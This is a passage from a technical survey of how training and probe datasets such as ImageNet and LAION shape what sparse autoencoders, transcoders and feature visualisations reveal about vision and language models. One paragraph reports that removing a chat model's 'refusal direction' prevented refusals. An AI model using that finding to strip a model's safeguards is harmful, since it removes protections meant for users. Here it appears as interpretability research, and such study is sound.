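where β sets how strongly activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that, for a given average activation, no other distribution stays closer to natural images by their measure. They also criticise the usual practice of keeping only pictures above a threshold, because a small change in the threshold can replace many of the pictures and change the apparent meaning.

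If s(x) is the same for all fur, the formula multiplies the probability of every furry picture by the same factor, so the proportions among them do not change. If 80% of the furry pictures in p show dogs, 80% of those in q do too, for any β. If the unit instead responds with 1.0 to dogs and 0.9 to other fur, setting β to 10 raises the share of dogs to 92%. Although the pictures come from a generator rather than a probe dataset, the generator was itself trained on a dataset, whose proportions reappear in the pictures the researcher has to interpret.

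## How sparse autoencoders reproduce the structure of their training data

A dataset's proportions can affect how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a model, even before anyone looks at the latents' top-activating images. Researchers fit an SAE to the activations that a set of pictures produces in a trained model, and common patterns in those activations affect the fit more than rare ones. If the pictures come from ImageNet, the many dog pictures strongly influence the latents, even if the model learned from other pictures.

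### The loss

Let h be the list of n activations that a picture produces in one layer. The encoder turns h into m latent activations,

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ),

where the weights eᵢ and the constants cᵢ are learned. The decoder's sum, ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ, approximates h, and each direction dᵢ has length 1. Fitting adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over the fitting data, of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

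The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that keeps most latents at zero, with its strength set by λ. If the length of each d were not fixed, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every z and lengthening every d. A common variant, the TopK SAE, replaces the penalty by keeping only the k largest latent activations for each input.

This loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so a latent can lower it by helping to reconstruct the autoencoder's training data sparsely, even if the model does not use that latent's direction.

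### Why common features come first

Suppose a feature with direction f occurs in a share p of the inputs, always with magnitude a. If no latent represents it, the SAE makes an error of a² each time it occurs. A latent that points along f and has activation z reduces this cost to (a − z)² + λz. The cost is lowest at z = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. Representing the feature therefore saves

a² − (λa − λ²/4) = (a − λ/2)²

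each time it occurs, and lowers the expected loss by p(a − λ/2)². If a is not greater than λ/2, the best activation is zero and the latent saves nothing.

The saving is positive however small p is, so with unlimited latents, frequency would not affect whether the SAE represents a feature. With a limited number, the loss is lowest when the latents represent the features with the largest savings. Dogs appear in about 12% of ImageNet's pictures and a typical single class in 0.1%. If a dog feature and a feature of that class are equally strong, the dog feature saves 120 times as much. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the savings are 0.097 and 0.00081. The rarer feature would need a magnitude of about 10 to match the dog feature's saving.

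The derivation assumes that each feature has a fixed magnitude, that feature directions are at right angles to each other, that each latent responds to one feature, and that fitting finds the best solution. A layer with more features than neurons violates the second assumption, so the formula is better for ranking features than for predicting how many an SAE will find. For a TopK SAE, λ is zero and the saving is pa², as long as no input contains more than k features.

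Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the same ranking from similar assumptions. They find that when features are simply present or absent, the best SAE with N latents represents the N most frequent features. They note that this agrees with an earlier finding that SAEs trained on a large language model learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

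A more direct test uses artificial activations, for which the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated lists of 100 activations, each list a sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200. They fitted four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each, one for each feature. In one version of the data, the features' probabilities of appearing ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

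The most frequent 8% of features account for about 54% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct these activations fairly well while missing most features. But uneven frequency cannot be the only problem, because the same three types of SAE recovered almost none of the features in another version of the data where all features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. With 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, other sets of directions can reconstruct the data nearly as well as the true ones.

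### Features that always occur together

Reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together, because one latent along the sum of their directions can replace both. The sparsity penalty is also lower for this merged latent. Suppose a model has directions for cartons and watermarks at right angles to each other, each with magnitude 1, and that in the fitting data every carton has a watermark and nothing else does. The merged latent needs an activation of about √2, or 1.41, while two separate latents need activations that add up to about 2. With λ = 0.2, the loss on each carton image is 0.27 with the merged latent and 0.38 with separate ones. Merging also reduces the number of latents a TopK SAE needs for these images, because the merged latent takes up only one of the k places.

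Adding cartons without watermarks to the fitting data does surprisingly little to help the SAE learn separate latents for "carton" and "watermark". Latents for "carton" and "carton with watermark" then give a lower loss, because each picture needs only one of them. The fitting data must also include watermarks on other things. If the SAE has only two latents for these features, separate latents give a lower loss than the other pair once watermarks without cartons are about a quarter as common as watermarked cartons.

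More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as a dataset grows, an SAE fitted to a random part of it approaches the same features as one fitted to all of it. The proof requires the loss to have only one best set of features. Even then, the SAEs could all learn a single "watermarked carton" feature while the model represents watermarks and cartons separately, because the theorem covers only whether SAEs learn the same features as each other.

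Standard SAEs also have trouble with objects that appear in varied combinations. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made 12 sets of collages, with each collage showing four objects from a pool of 9 to 20. They passed the collages through image models and fitted SAEs with one latent per object. They then measured how accurately the best latent for each object indicated whether that object was present. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE scored 81%, which is modest because always answering "absent" would score 56% with nine objects and 80% with 20. Their proposed modified SAE scored 94–95%.

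### Extra latents for common things

An SAE may use several latents for a common feature before it uses any for a rare one. Suppose it already has latents for dogs and for grass, and 3% of the pictures show a dog on grass (an invented figure). With the magnitudes and penalty used above, adding a latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.107 on each of these pictures, or by 0.0032 on average across all pictures. A latent for a new feature in 0.1% of pictures lowers the average loss by only 0.00081. Adding the "dog on grass" latent therefore reduces the loss more, even though the existing latents already cover both parts.

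The same can happen with continuous features, such as the angle of a dog's head. Michaud and colleagues showed this by fitting small SAEs to points on a circle. Adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens, each covering a short arc. Such tiling is a problem if it uses up latents that could have represented rarer features.

How serious this is depends on two rates. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls in proportion to n^−β as it receives n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents finds grows only as

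N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was continuous. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues also give evidence that this may not happen in practice. Points on a circle all have the same magnitude, but real features vary in strength. When the researchers varied the points' distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They do not know which case is closer to real networks.

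Their results from InceptionV1 are also ambiguous. They fitted an SAE with 7,680 latents to one of its layers, and many of the latents pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent. This could be tiling or duplication. Two identical latents that split an activation between them incur the same total penalty as one, so the loss does little to prevent copies.

### SAEs on InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is known to represent curve orientation, which is a continuous feature. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) fitted SAEs to five early layers of the network using ImageNet's training images. Some latents matched known curve-detecting neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons. Gorton tested the latents on artificial curves of known orientation and radius, so the result does not depend on which curves are common in ImageNet photographs.

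Gorton interprets the new detectors as features spread over several neurons. This is plausible, but an SAE that divides a continuous range of orientations among its latents would also produce latents between the neurons' preferred orientations. The artificial curves show what the latents respond to, but they don't show whether the network represents those orientations as separate features.

One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty λ, the latent that responded to both became weaker and the other two became stronger. This supports the suspicion that the combined latent was a failure of the SAE, but it also means that which features the SAE finds depends on λ.

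Gorton also describes a neuron that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. The neuron's stronger response to fur shows that the network carries some information about furry boundaries. But ImageNet has so many furry animals that a separate latent for "boundary with fur" would lower the SAE's loss even if the network combined a general boundary feature with a fur feature, just as a latent for "dog on grass" would. Fitting the same SAE to pictures with less fur would help to show whether the network has a separate feature for furry boundaries or combines the other two.

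A network like InceptionV1 produces a separate list of activations at each position in a picture, so the relevant frequency is the share of positions rather than pictures. Suppose dogs appear in 12% of pictures and cover 40% of the positions in each, while a watermark appears in 0.1% of pictures and covers 5% of the positions (the coverage figures are invented). Dogs then appear in 120 times as many pictures as the watermark but account for 960 times as many positions.

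Gorton sampled ten positions from each picture, choosing those with large activations more often to avoid using computation on plain backgrounds. The proportions of the fitting data therefore differed slightly from ImageNet's, giving more influence to features that occur where the network responds strongly and less to features of plain backgrounds.

Gorton examined images from ten levels of activation, which reduces the risk of naming a latent after its top images alone. Gorton presents the findings as examples rather than a systematic evaluation.

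### Random networks and random directions

If an SAE mostly describes its fitting data, it might find interpretable latents even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and fitted SAEs to both versions. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second step measured how well the model could use that explanation to recognise the words that activated the latent.

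The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues ran a control in which each word received new random numbers each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The interpretable latents in the random networks therefore seem to depend on the same word always entering the network in the same form.

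In random networks, each latent tended to respond to only one or a few words or word fragments. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as would be expected if those layers represent more abstract things. The interpretability score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score does not show that a latent reflects something the model has learned. They do not conclude that trained and random networks have the same features.

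In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but thought that the automatic scoring method partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model.

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one, interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. In the other, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse, since most words are rare. Their result may not carry over to ImageNet, because images are not made of words. A random image network might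 preserve enough colour and texture to produce latents for grass or fur, but probably not for a breed of dog.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. They fitted these SAEs to the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

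The third baseline nearly matched ordinary SAEs. Its interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.5 for guessing. When a simple classifier had to recognise a concept from one latent, its accuracy was 0.69 with the baseline and 0.72 with ordinary SAEs. On a test of changing one fact in the model's output without changing others, the baseline scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

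However, this baseline is less random than it may appear. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other chosen direction, whereas two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also trained without restriction, and it determines which texts activate a latent and therefore most of what the interpretability score measures.

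The fully fixed baselines did worse. One ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance, the partly fixed version 79%, the version with a fixed decoder 58%, and the version with a fixed encoder 60%. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The usual measures can therefore detect some failures to learn, but they hardly distinguish an ordinary SAE from one whose directions must stay close to random values. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

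### Repeated fits

An SAE's latents also depend on the random initial values of its weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and differing only in these initial values, shared about 30% of their features. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature or that the SAE's training data contain too few examples of it.

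Fel and colleagues found that SAEs fitted to image models also learn different latents from run to run. They fitted SAEs to DINOv2's activations on ImageNet, matched the latents from different runs one to one, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The average for TopK SAEs was only 0.54. Changing 5% or 10% of the fitting data had a similar effect to changing the starting values.

A modified SAE ties its directions more closely to the data by requiring each latent's direction to be a weighted average of 32,000 typical activations, plus a small correction. The similarity between directions learned in different runs rose to 0.93, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The modified SAE's latents also lay closer to the directions that classifiers use for their classes. For one vision transformer, the average similarity between each class direction and its nearest latent was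 0.50 with the largest modified SAE and 0.29 with the largest standard one.

But stability does not remove a dataset artefact. If cartons and watermarks always occur together in the fitting data, every weighted average of the examples contains them in the same proportion, so repeated runs can produce the same merged latent. Fel and colleagues found a latent in DINOv2 that responds to dogs' shadows, and they suggest that DINOv2 may use shadows to estimate depth. Because ImageNet has so many dogs, it would be useful to know whether the latent also responds to other animals' shadows.

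### Changing the fitting data

The clearest demonstration that an SAE depends on the data used to fit it comes from a language model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) fitted two SAEs to the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other using conversations with chatbots. They compared how well each SAE represented the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

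On conversations, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE 75%. One latent from the chat SAE also approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The most relevant chat latents responded at the end of harmful requests, while the closest Pile latent responded more generally to words such as "bomb". Removing the chat latent's direction from the model also prevented more refusals than removing the Pile latent's direction.

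Kissane and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than text that merely mentions harm. They also fitted SAEs to the base model, which had not been trained for chat. A base-model SAE fitted on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE fitted on the Pile, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model for this task. The study used one small model and one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the details.

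How researchers sample the data also affects the latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling, which preserves the original frequencies on average, with a method that favours activations unlike those already chosen. Random sampling generally gave better reconstruction, but favouring dissimilar activations gave better interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. A similar method could reduce the influence of dogs on an SAE fitted to ImageNet, though Ghosh and colleagues tested only language models.

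*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) trained SAEs for image models on either ImageNet or Open Images and tested them on both. The table shows the share of variance explained by TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, of which 32 can be active at once. The ViT learned from class labels, and CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from captioned images.

| Model | ImageNet SAE on ImageNet | Open Images SAE on ImageNet | Open Images SAE on Open Images | ImageNet SAE on Open Images |
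|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.694 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.774 | 0.628 | 0.685 | 0.668 |
| ViT | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.659 | 0.632 |

Every SAE in the table did better than its counterpart on the dataset it was fitted to, but the differences were much larger on ImageNet. One possible reason is that ImageNet's narrow classes, such as its dog breeds, require specialised latents that are of little use for Open Images. Another is that the ImageNet SAEs were trained on about 2.5 times as many pictures. With 128 active latents, CLIP's ImageNet SAE did better on Open Images than the SAE fitted to that dataset (0.825 against 0.810), which suggests that the number of pictures matters.

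The small losses on Open Images do not show that the ImageNet SAEs found the same features, since Kissane and colleagues' SAEs also differed by only a few percentage points in explained variance. Jacquier and colleagues did not compare individual latents between SAEs fitted to different datasets.

They also measured how strongly each latent was associated with a single ImageNet class. For CLIP, an average of 22% of the validation images that activated a latent came from its most common class. They treated a higher share as a sign that a latent was more interpretable, but a latent for hummingbird feeders could score as high as one for hummingbirds if feeders appear only in pictures from the hummingbird class.

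## Tests that separate the dataset from the representation

To tell whether a latent represents hummingbird feeders or hummingbirds, a researcher has to change something and see whether the latent's response changes. Researchers can vary the probe images, the contents of a single picture, the model's internal activations, the training data, or the model itself.

### One unit and five kinds of test

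The nine training images that most activate a unit in an ImageNet-trained network might all show a hummingbird at a feeder. This is unlikely to be chance, because about 30% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures show at least part of a feeder. If the unit responded equally to all hummingbirds, the probability of all nine showing a feeder would be 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. But the unit might respond to something that goes with feeders, such as red plastic flowers or a hovering bird photographed from close up. If it is an SAE latent, it might also represent "hummingbird at a feeder" because the two appeared together so often in the data used to fit the SAE.

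| What changes | Outcome | What it implies about the "feeder" label |
|---|---|---|
| Probe images | The unit responds to empty feeders but not to hummingbirds elsewhere | The unit detects feeders, or something they share, such as red plastic |
| Probe images | The unit responds to hummingbirds elsewhere but not to empty feeders | The label came from the probe images |
| Probe images | The unit responds only to a bird and a feeder together | The unit detects the combination, or an SAE merged two features |
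| Input | Erasing the feeder lowers the response, and pasting one onto a lawn raises it | The feeder itself causes the response |
| Input | Neither change affects the response | The label came from something else in the pictures |
| Internals | Ablating the unit lowers the "hummingbird" score on pictures of feeders | The model uses the unit for this class, whatever the unit detects |
| Internals | Ablating the unit changes nothing | The model ignores the unit or has the same information elsewhere, and the label may still be right |
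| Training data | No such unit forms when feeders are equally common in all classes | The link between feeders and hummingbirds produced the unit |
| Training data | A similar unit still forms | Pictures of feeders are enough to produce it |
| Model | A network with random weights has a similar unit | The label may come from the probe images or the tool |
| Model | A network with random weights has no such unit | Training helped to produce the unit |

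Changing the input or the probe images tests whether "feeder" is the right name for the unit. Ablation tests whether the model uses the unit. Retraining and null models test where the unit came from.

A network with random weights is a weak null model here. Random language models produced latents that scored well for interpretability, and a random image network might well have a unit that responds to red, shiny things. A network trained on the same pictures with the feeders retouched out would be a more informative comparison, because only the feeders would differ between the two training sets.

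### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues combined several of these tests to argue that some neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They offered seven arguments and recommended using the same ones to test other features.

| Argument | Evidence | Uses ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Pictures synthesised to activate the neurons reliably contain curves | No |
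| Dataset examples | Pictures that activate a neuron strongly show curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately show less perfect or slightly rotated ones | Yes |
| Synthetic examples | The neurons respond to artificial curves near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | No |
| Joint tuning | As a picture rotates, one neuron's response fades and that of the neuron for the next orientation grows | Yes |
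| Feature implementation | The weights leading into the neurons amount to a procedure for detecting curves | Not directly |
| Feature use | The neurons feed into later ones for circles, spirals and other curved things | Not directly |
| Handwritten circuits | Neurons with weights set by hand, following this account, behave much like the originals | Not directly |

Only the dataset examples and joint tuning need ImageNet pictures as probes. Joint tuning is the stronger test because the picture's subject stays the same while its orientation changes.

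The three arguments based on weights are less independent of ImageNet than they seem. To recognise a curve-detecting procedure in the weights, a researcher has to know what the earlier neurons detect, and may have learned that from ImageNet pictures. This is a small problem for curves, which InceptionV1 detects only a few layers from the pixels. The imagined feeder unit would probably be in a late layer, where a researcher who mislabelled an earlier neuron could misinterpret the unit as a result.

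Synthetic examples take more work to make for complex features. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, and one could render a feeder the same way, with and without a bird.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments do not rule out some rare second kind of picture that also activates the curve neurons. This matters more for a suspected dataset artefact than for curves, because something rare in ImageNet may be common elsewhere.

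All seven arguments are about what a neuron detects and how the network uses it. The watermark unit in ResNet-18 could probably pass most of them, which would show that the detector is real, but not whether it would have formed without the carton images in ImageNet.

### Changing the training photographs

The most direct way to test whether a property of the dataset produced a feature is to change the property and retrain. Stojnić and colleagues did this with JPEG settings. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had done it a decade earlier with visible properties of the photographs, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016).

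The feature visualisations looked almost like real photographs because they were made with an image generator. The method adjusts the numbers fed into the generator, rather than the pixels, until the resulting picture strongly activates the chosen neuron. But the generator was trained on ImageNet, so the realistic colours and shapes might have come from it.

To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered ImageNet pictures. For one network they cut the pictures into quarters and rejoined them in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. They visualised the class outputs with the same generator as before. The visualisations of altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, while those of ordinary classes often looked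 natural. Since the generator was the same throughout, the differences must come from what the networks had learned.

Visualisations of ImageNet's dog classes often showed patches of fur instead of a whole animal. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with this kind of problem, including "Irish terrier" and "school bus", and moved pictures showing the whole object in a typical view into new classes. They then trained a model on the resulting 1,005 classes, and visualisations of the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers.

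Only 4% of the original Irish terrier pictures and 2% of the school bus pictures were of this type, compared with 49% for "brambling", a bird whose visualisations often showed the whole animal. The patches of fur therefore seem to reflect how people photographed the dogs in ImageNet, rather than a failure of the visualisation method.

Both experiments concern class outputs, which training ties directly to the photographs of each class. Neurons in the middle of a network might reflect the photographs less closely. The researchers also judged the results of both experiments by eye.

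The experiments also show only that the network can override the generator, so the generator may still add content of its own. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a synthesised lawn mower stands on grass, one can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator was presumably trained on many images of lawn mowers on grass too, and could be adding the grass. One could test this by training a network on lawn mowers without grass and visualising it with the same generator. Any grass in the resulting images would have to come from the generator.

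### Agreement among models trained on ImageNet

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare existing models. Olah and colleagues propose that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they call universality. Besides curve detectors, they found high-low frequency detectors in several networks, including some trained on Places365. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object.

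"Zoom In" describes its evidence for universality, the claim that different models learn similar features, as anecdotal. Correlated activations would not prove universality, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies can respond to nearly the same pictures. A convincing demonstration would identify the features separately in each model and show that similar weights connect them.

Even that would not rule out a dataset artefact if all the models had learned from ImageNet. Among the models Neuhaus and colleagues tested, all those trained only on ImageNet-1k relied heavily on spurious features. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much the accuracy of 89 models on each class depended on the presence of the usual cues. The results were strongly correlated between models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69.

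To rule out a shared artefact, researchers need to compare models trained on pictures that people chose in different ways.

### ImageNet and LAION

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, show how much the selection method matters. They rebuilt ImageNet from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, using only the captions. A picture qualified for a class if its caption contained one of the class's names and CLIP's text encoder rated the caption similar enough to the class's definition. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

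Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about two points between the two datasets, so LAIONet's pictures do not seem to be harder in general, although CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet because its text encoder helped to select the pictures. The main difference was that LAIONet's pictures were more varied. In almost two thirds of the classes, they resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's did, and ImageNet models tended to do worse on those classes.

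Shirali and Hardt attribute this to the workers who checked ImageNet's pictures. A worker who sees a picture can reject it because it shows the object from an odd angle or shows an unusual example. LAIONet's pictures were selected using only their captions, such as "hummingbird in our garden", so they are as varied as pictures with such captions normally are. More formally, once the caption is known, selection for LAIONet gives no further information about the picture, whereas selection for ImageNet does.

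Shirali and Hardt give three further pieces of evidence. In a later remake of ImageNet's test set, the versions whose pictures fewer workers had approved were more like LAIONet. The original captions survive for about a third of ImageNet's pictures, and it is often unclear from them why a picture ended up in its class. The pictures they found by searching LAION for similar captions were still more varied than ImageNet's.

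A feature that appears both in models trained on ImageNet and in models trained on LAION is unlikely to result from the ImageNet workers' preference for typical pictures. It could still result from something the two collections share, since both come from the web and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in both. If an ImageNet model and a LAION model both have a feature that favors a certain pose, that is good evidence that the preference is not specific to ImageNet's selection. Finding a watermark detector in both models, however, would be poor evidence that one would form without web images.

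### Test sets that favour the other model

Comparing models across training sets is also difficult because the test pictures often come from the failures of one type of model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that most tests of spurious features target ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal to test CLIP instead. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and sorted them by background. They then kept the classes in which the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The dataset has 45 classes, each with an easy background and a hard one.

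The model's accuracy on polar bears was 97.6% against snow and 70.9% against grass. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy backgrounds to 37.0% on the hard ones. Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, lost between 9 and 24 percentage points. ImageNet models lost less, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust to these cues.

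The drops in other CLIP models are good evidence that the cues are not specific to the model used for selection. The comparison with ImageNet models is less convincing, because Wang and colleagues chose pictures on which a CLIP model failed. If they had used an ImageNet model instead, the ranking might have been reversed. For example, *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP partly on 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found using ImageNet models, and reports that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers were. A fairer comparison would choose the cues without using either type of model, or include the failures of both.

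CounterAnimal also shows that a difference between two sets of photographs is not enough to identify a cue. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut the animals out of CounterAnimal's photographs, put them on a grey background and cropped the result. If the original backgrounds were the only cause of the gap between the easy and hard groups, it should have disappeared. Every CLIP model still had a gap of more than five points, and for two of them the gap hardly changed, at about 10 points and 6 points.

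The animals must therefore differ between the groups in ways that affect these models. For example, a vulture in a tree has a different pose from one in the sky. A feeder unit could raise the same problem, since hummingbirds hover at feeders and often sit still elsewhere. Comparing photographs with and without feeders would mix the effect of the feeder with the effect of the pose, but erasing the feeder from a photograph would leave the bird's pose unchanged.

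### Reading links between features from the weights

All these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng use the connections between a vision transformer's features to look for cues automatically.

Each layer of a vision transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token separately. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reconstruct its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features also help predict the MLP outputs of all later layers.

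Suppose that feature s adds the direction d(s, l) to the predicted output of layer l, and that a later feature t responds to activations along the direction e(t). The weight of the link between them is

w(s→t) = [Σₗ d(s, l)] · e(t),

where the sum runs over the layers between s and t. Once the transcoder is trained, these directions are fixed, so calculating w requires no pictures. But a layer has many more features than dimensions, and two unrelated features can have a large w by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active:

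ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) × w(s→t).

To test whether these links affect the model's classifications, they chose 50 ImageNet classes at random and, for each class, held the ten most strongly linked earlier features at their average activations. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the validation images.

| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | ViT trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
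| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the highest co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten with the highest w | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten with the highest ŵ | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In all three models, ablating the features with the highest ŵ lowered accuracy the most. The evidence is strong for CLIP and the labelled ViT but weaker for DINO, where ablating these features lowered accuracy by only five points more than ablating those with the highest w. Ablating random features raised CLIP's accuracy by six points.

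Some of the advantage of ŵ may also come from the test itself. If a feature is almost always inactive, fixing it at its average changes little on most pictures. Weighting by co-activation favours features that are often active, and ablating those can affect many pictures. But co-activation alone did much less damage than ŵ, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

To find spurious cues, Chen and colleagues start with the feature that most influences a class score. They then look for earlier features that are strongly linked to it but rarely active at the same time in pictures of the class. They reason that something the model relies on but that seldom appears with the object is probably not part of it. They pool pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other labelled datasets, LVIS and Visual Genome, to avoid depending on how one dataset was selected. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the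 method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported.

### How the dataset gets back into the links

Chen and colleagues describe their map of links as independent of the input. This is true of w, but the weighting in ŵ, which makes the links more useful, also makes them depend on the pictures used to measure co-activation. If the features for graffiti and freight cars are active together in 0.2% of one collection's pictures and 0.02% of another's, ŵ is ten times as high with the first collection, although the model is the same.

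Chen and colleagues trained all the transcoders on ImageNet's training images, including the transcoders for CLIP, which was trained on other images. A transcoder can therefore merge two things that always appear together in ImageNet into one feature, much as an SAE can.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits CLIP's weight matrices into directions and finds written concepts that match each one. This requires no probe images, so co-occurrence in a probe dataset plays no part. To remove background features, the paper uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each direction's concepts relate to backgrounds or locations, and deletes the directions rated 3 or higher. But someone has to decide in advance that backgrounds are the problem, so the method would not reveal an unexpected cue such as a watermark.

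The rule that Chen and colleagues use for flagging spurious cues can also miss some and flag genuine ones. If nearly every picture of a puck shows ice, the ice feature is often active with the puck feature, so the method would classify ice as a genuine cause of the prediction. Pooling datasets helps only if the added pictures show pucks away from ice. Conversely, the method could classify a real but seldom visible part of an object, such as the underside of a car, as spurious.

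Chen and colleagues illustrate discovery with only two classes, and the answers for both were already known. They do not report how many of the cues found by Neuhaus and colleagues their method recovers, or how often it flags something harmless. A person still has to name each feature, usually from its top-activating images.

### Removing background features

Chen and colleagues tested removal on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. A classifier that relies on the background therefore does badly on waterbirds on land.

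In one study, researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of a CLIP model. They listed the features that mattered for training images with water backgrounds and the features that mattered for those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features on both lists identify birds and that features on only one list identify backgrounds, and fixed the background features at their average values. The table compares this with other methods, including SpLiCE, which describes CLIP's output as a mixture of named concepts and lets a person remove those related to land.

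| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

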